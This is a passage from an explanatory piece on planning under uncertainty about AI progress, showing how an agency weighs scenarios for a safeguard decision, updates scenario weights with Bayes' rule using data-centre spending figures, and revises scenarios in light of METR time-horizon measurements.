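|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | 70% | Pay for the safeguard |
| A slowdown | 40% | Wait |
| A cap | 15% | Wait |

Someone who acted on the combined 55.5% would pay in every future, including the 40% in which waiting would have been better. The agency should still update the chances in the table before deciding, because a crossing in 2027, or a year without one, would change them.

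If the safeguard takes a year to build, however, the agency has to decide before the data arrive and does need the combined figure. It might also split the decision, starting on the cheap parts that take longest and leaving the expensive parts until later. The planner doesn't need a weight for a policy that the agency controls, because they can compare the futures with and without that policy. The British scenarios leave out new British policy for this reason.

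Between now and the decision, the planner can update the weights with Bayes' rule. The planner multiplies each weight by the probability of the new data in that scenario, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that for two quarters in a row, AI companies spend less on data centres than they had planned. The planner thinks the chance of this was 20% with continued growth, 70% with a slowdown and 50% with a cap.

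| Scenario | Old weight | Chance of the spending data | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Slowdown | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Cap | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The combined chance of a crossing falls from 55.5% to about 46%, assuming the spending data affect only the scenarios' weights. The chance of a crossing within each scenario should also fall if companies cut spending because their newest models were disappointing, but it should rise if they cut spending because better algorithms had reduced their need for chips.

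New measurements of AI ability can make scenarios out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in their first scenario AI stays at roughly its October 2025 level until 2030. METR's time horizon has since risen to 27 hours, so a planner should give that scenario much less weight, at least for software.

In the third scenario, in which progress continues, AI systems in 2030 can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. The earlier extrapolations reached a one-month time horizon by mid-2028 at the latest. AI systems may take longer to reach that horizon in other kinds of professional work, but a planner using these scenarios should consider making the third scenario's date earlier as well as changing its weight.
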